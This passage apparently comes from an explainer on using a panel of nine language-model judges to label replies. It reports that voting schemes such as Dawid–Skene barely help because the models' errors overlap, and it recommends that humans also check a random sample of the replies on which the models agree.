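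More sophisticated voting hardly helped. Giving accurate models more weight, or using the Dawid–Skene method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

A panel can still help a team that doesn't know which model is best. In the main experiment, the nine models were right 67.5% of the time on average, 4.5 points less than the panel. Some of the shared "errors" may also be defensible readings that a large minority of the 100 people chose. But the models' errors overlapped just as much when they chose between two replies, which is closer to how teams use judges.

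The shop shouldn't replace human labels with agreement between models. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong when they all agreed. So if the shop sends people the replies on which the models disagree, it should also send them a random sample of the rest, as it would when an expert settles A and B's disputes.
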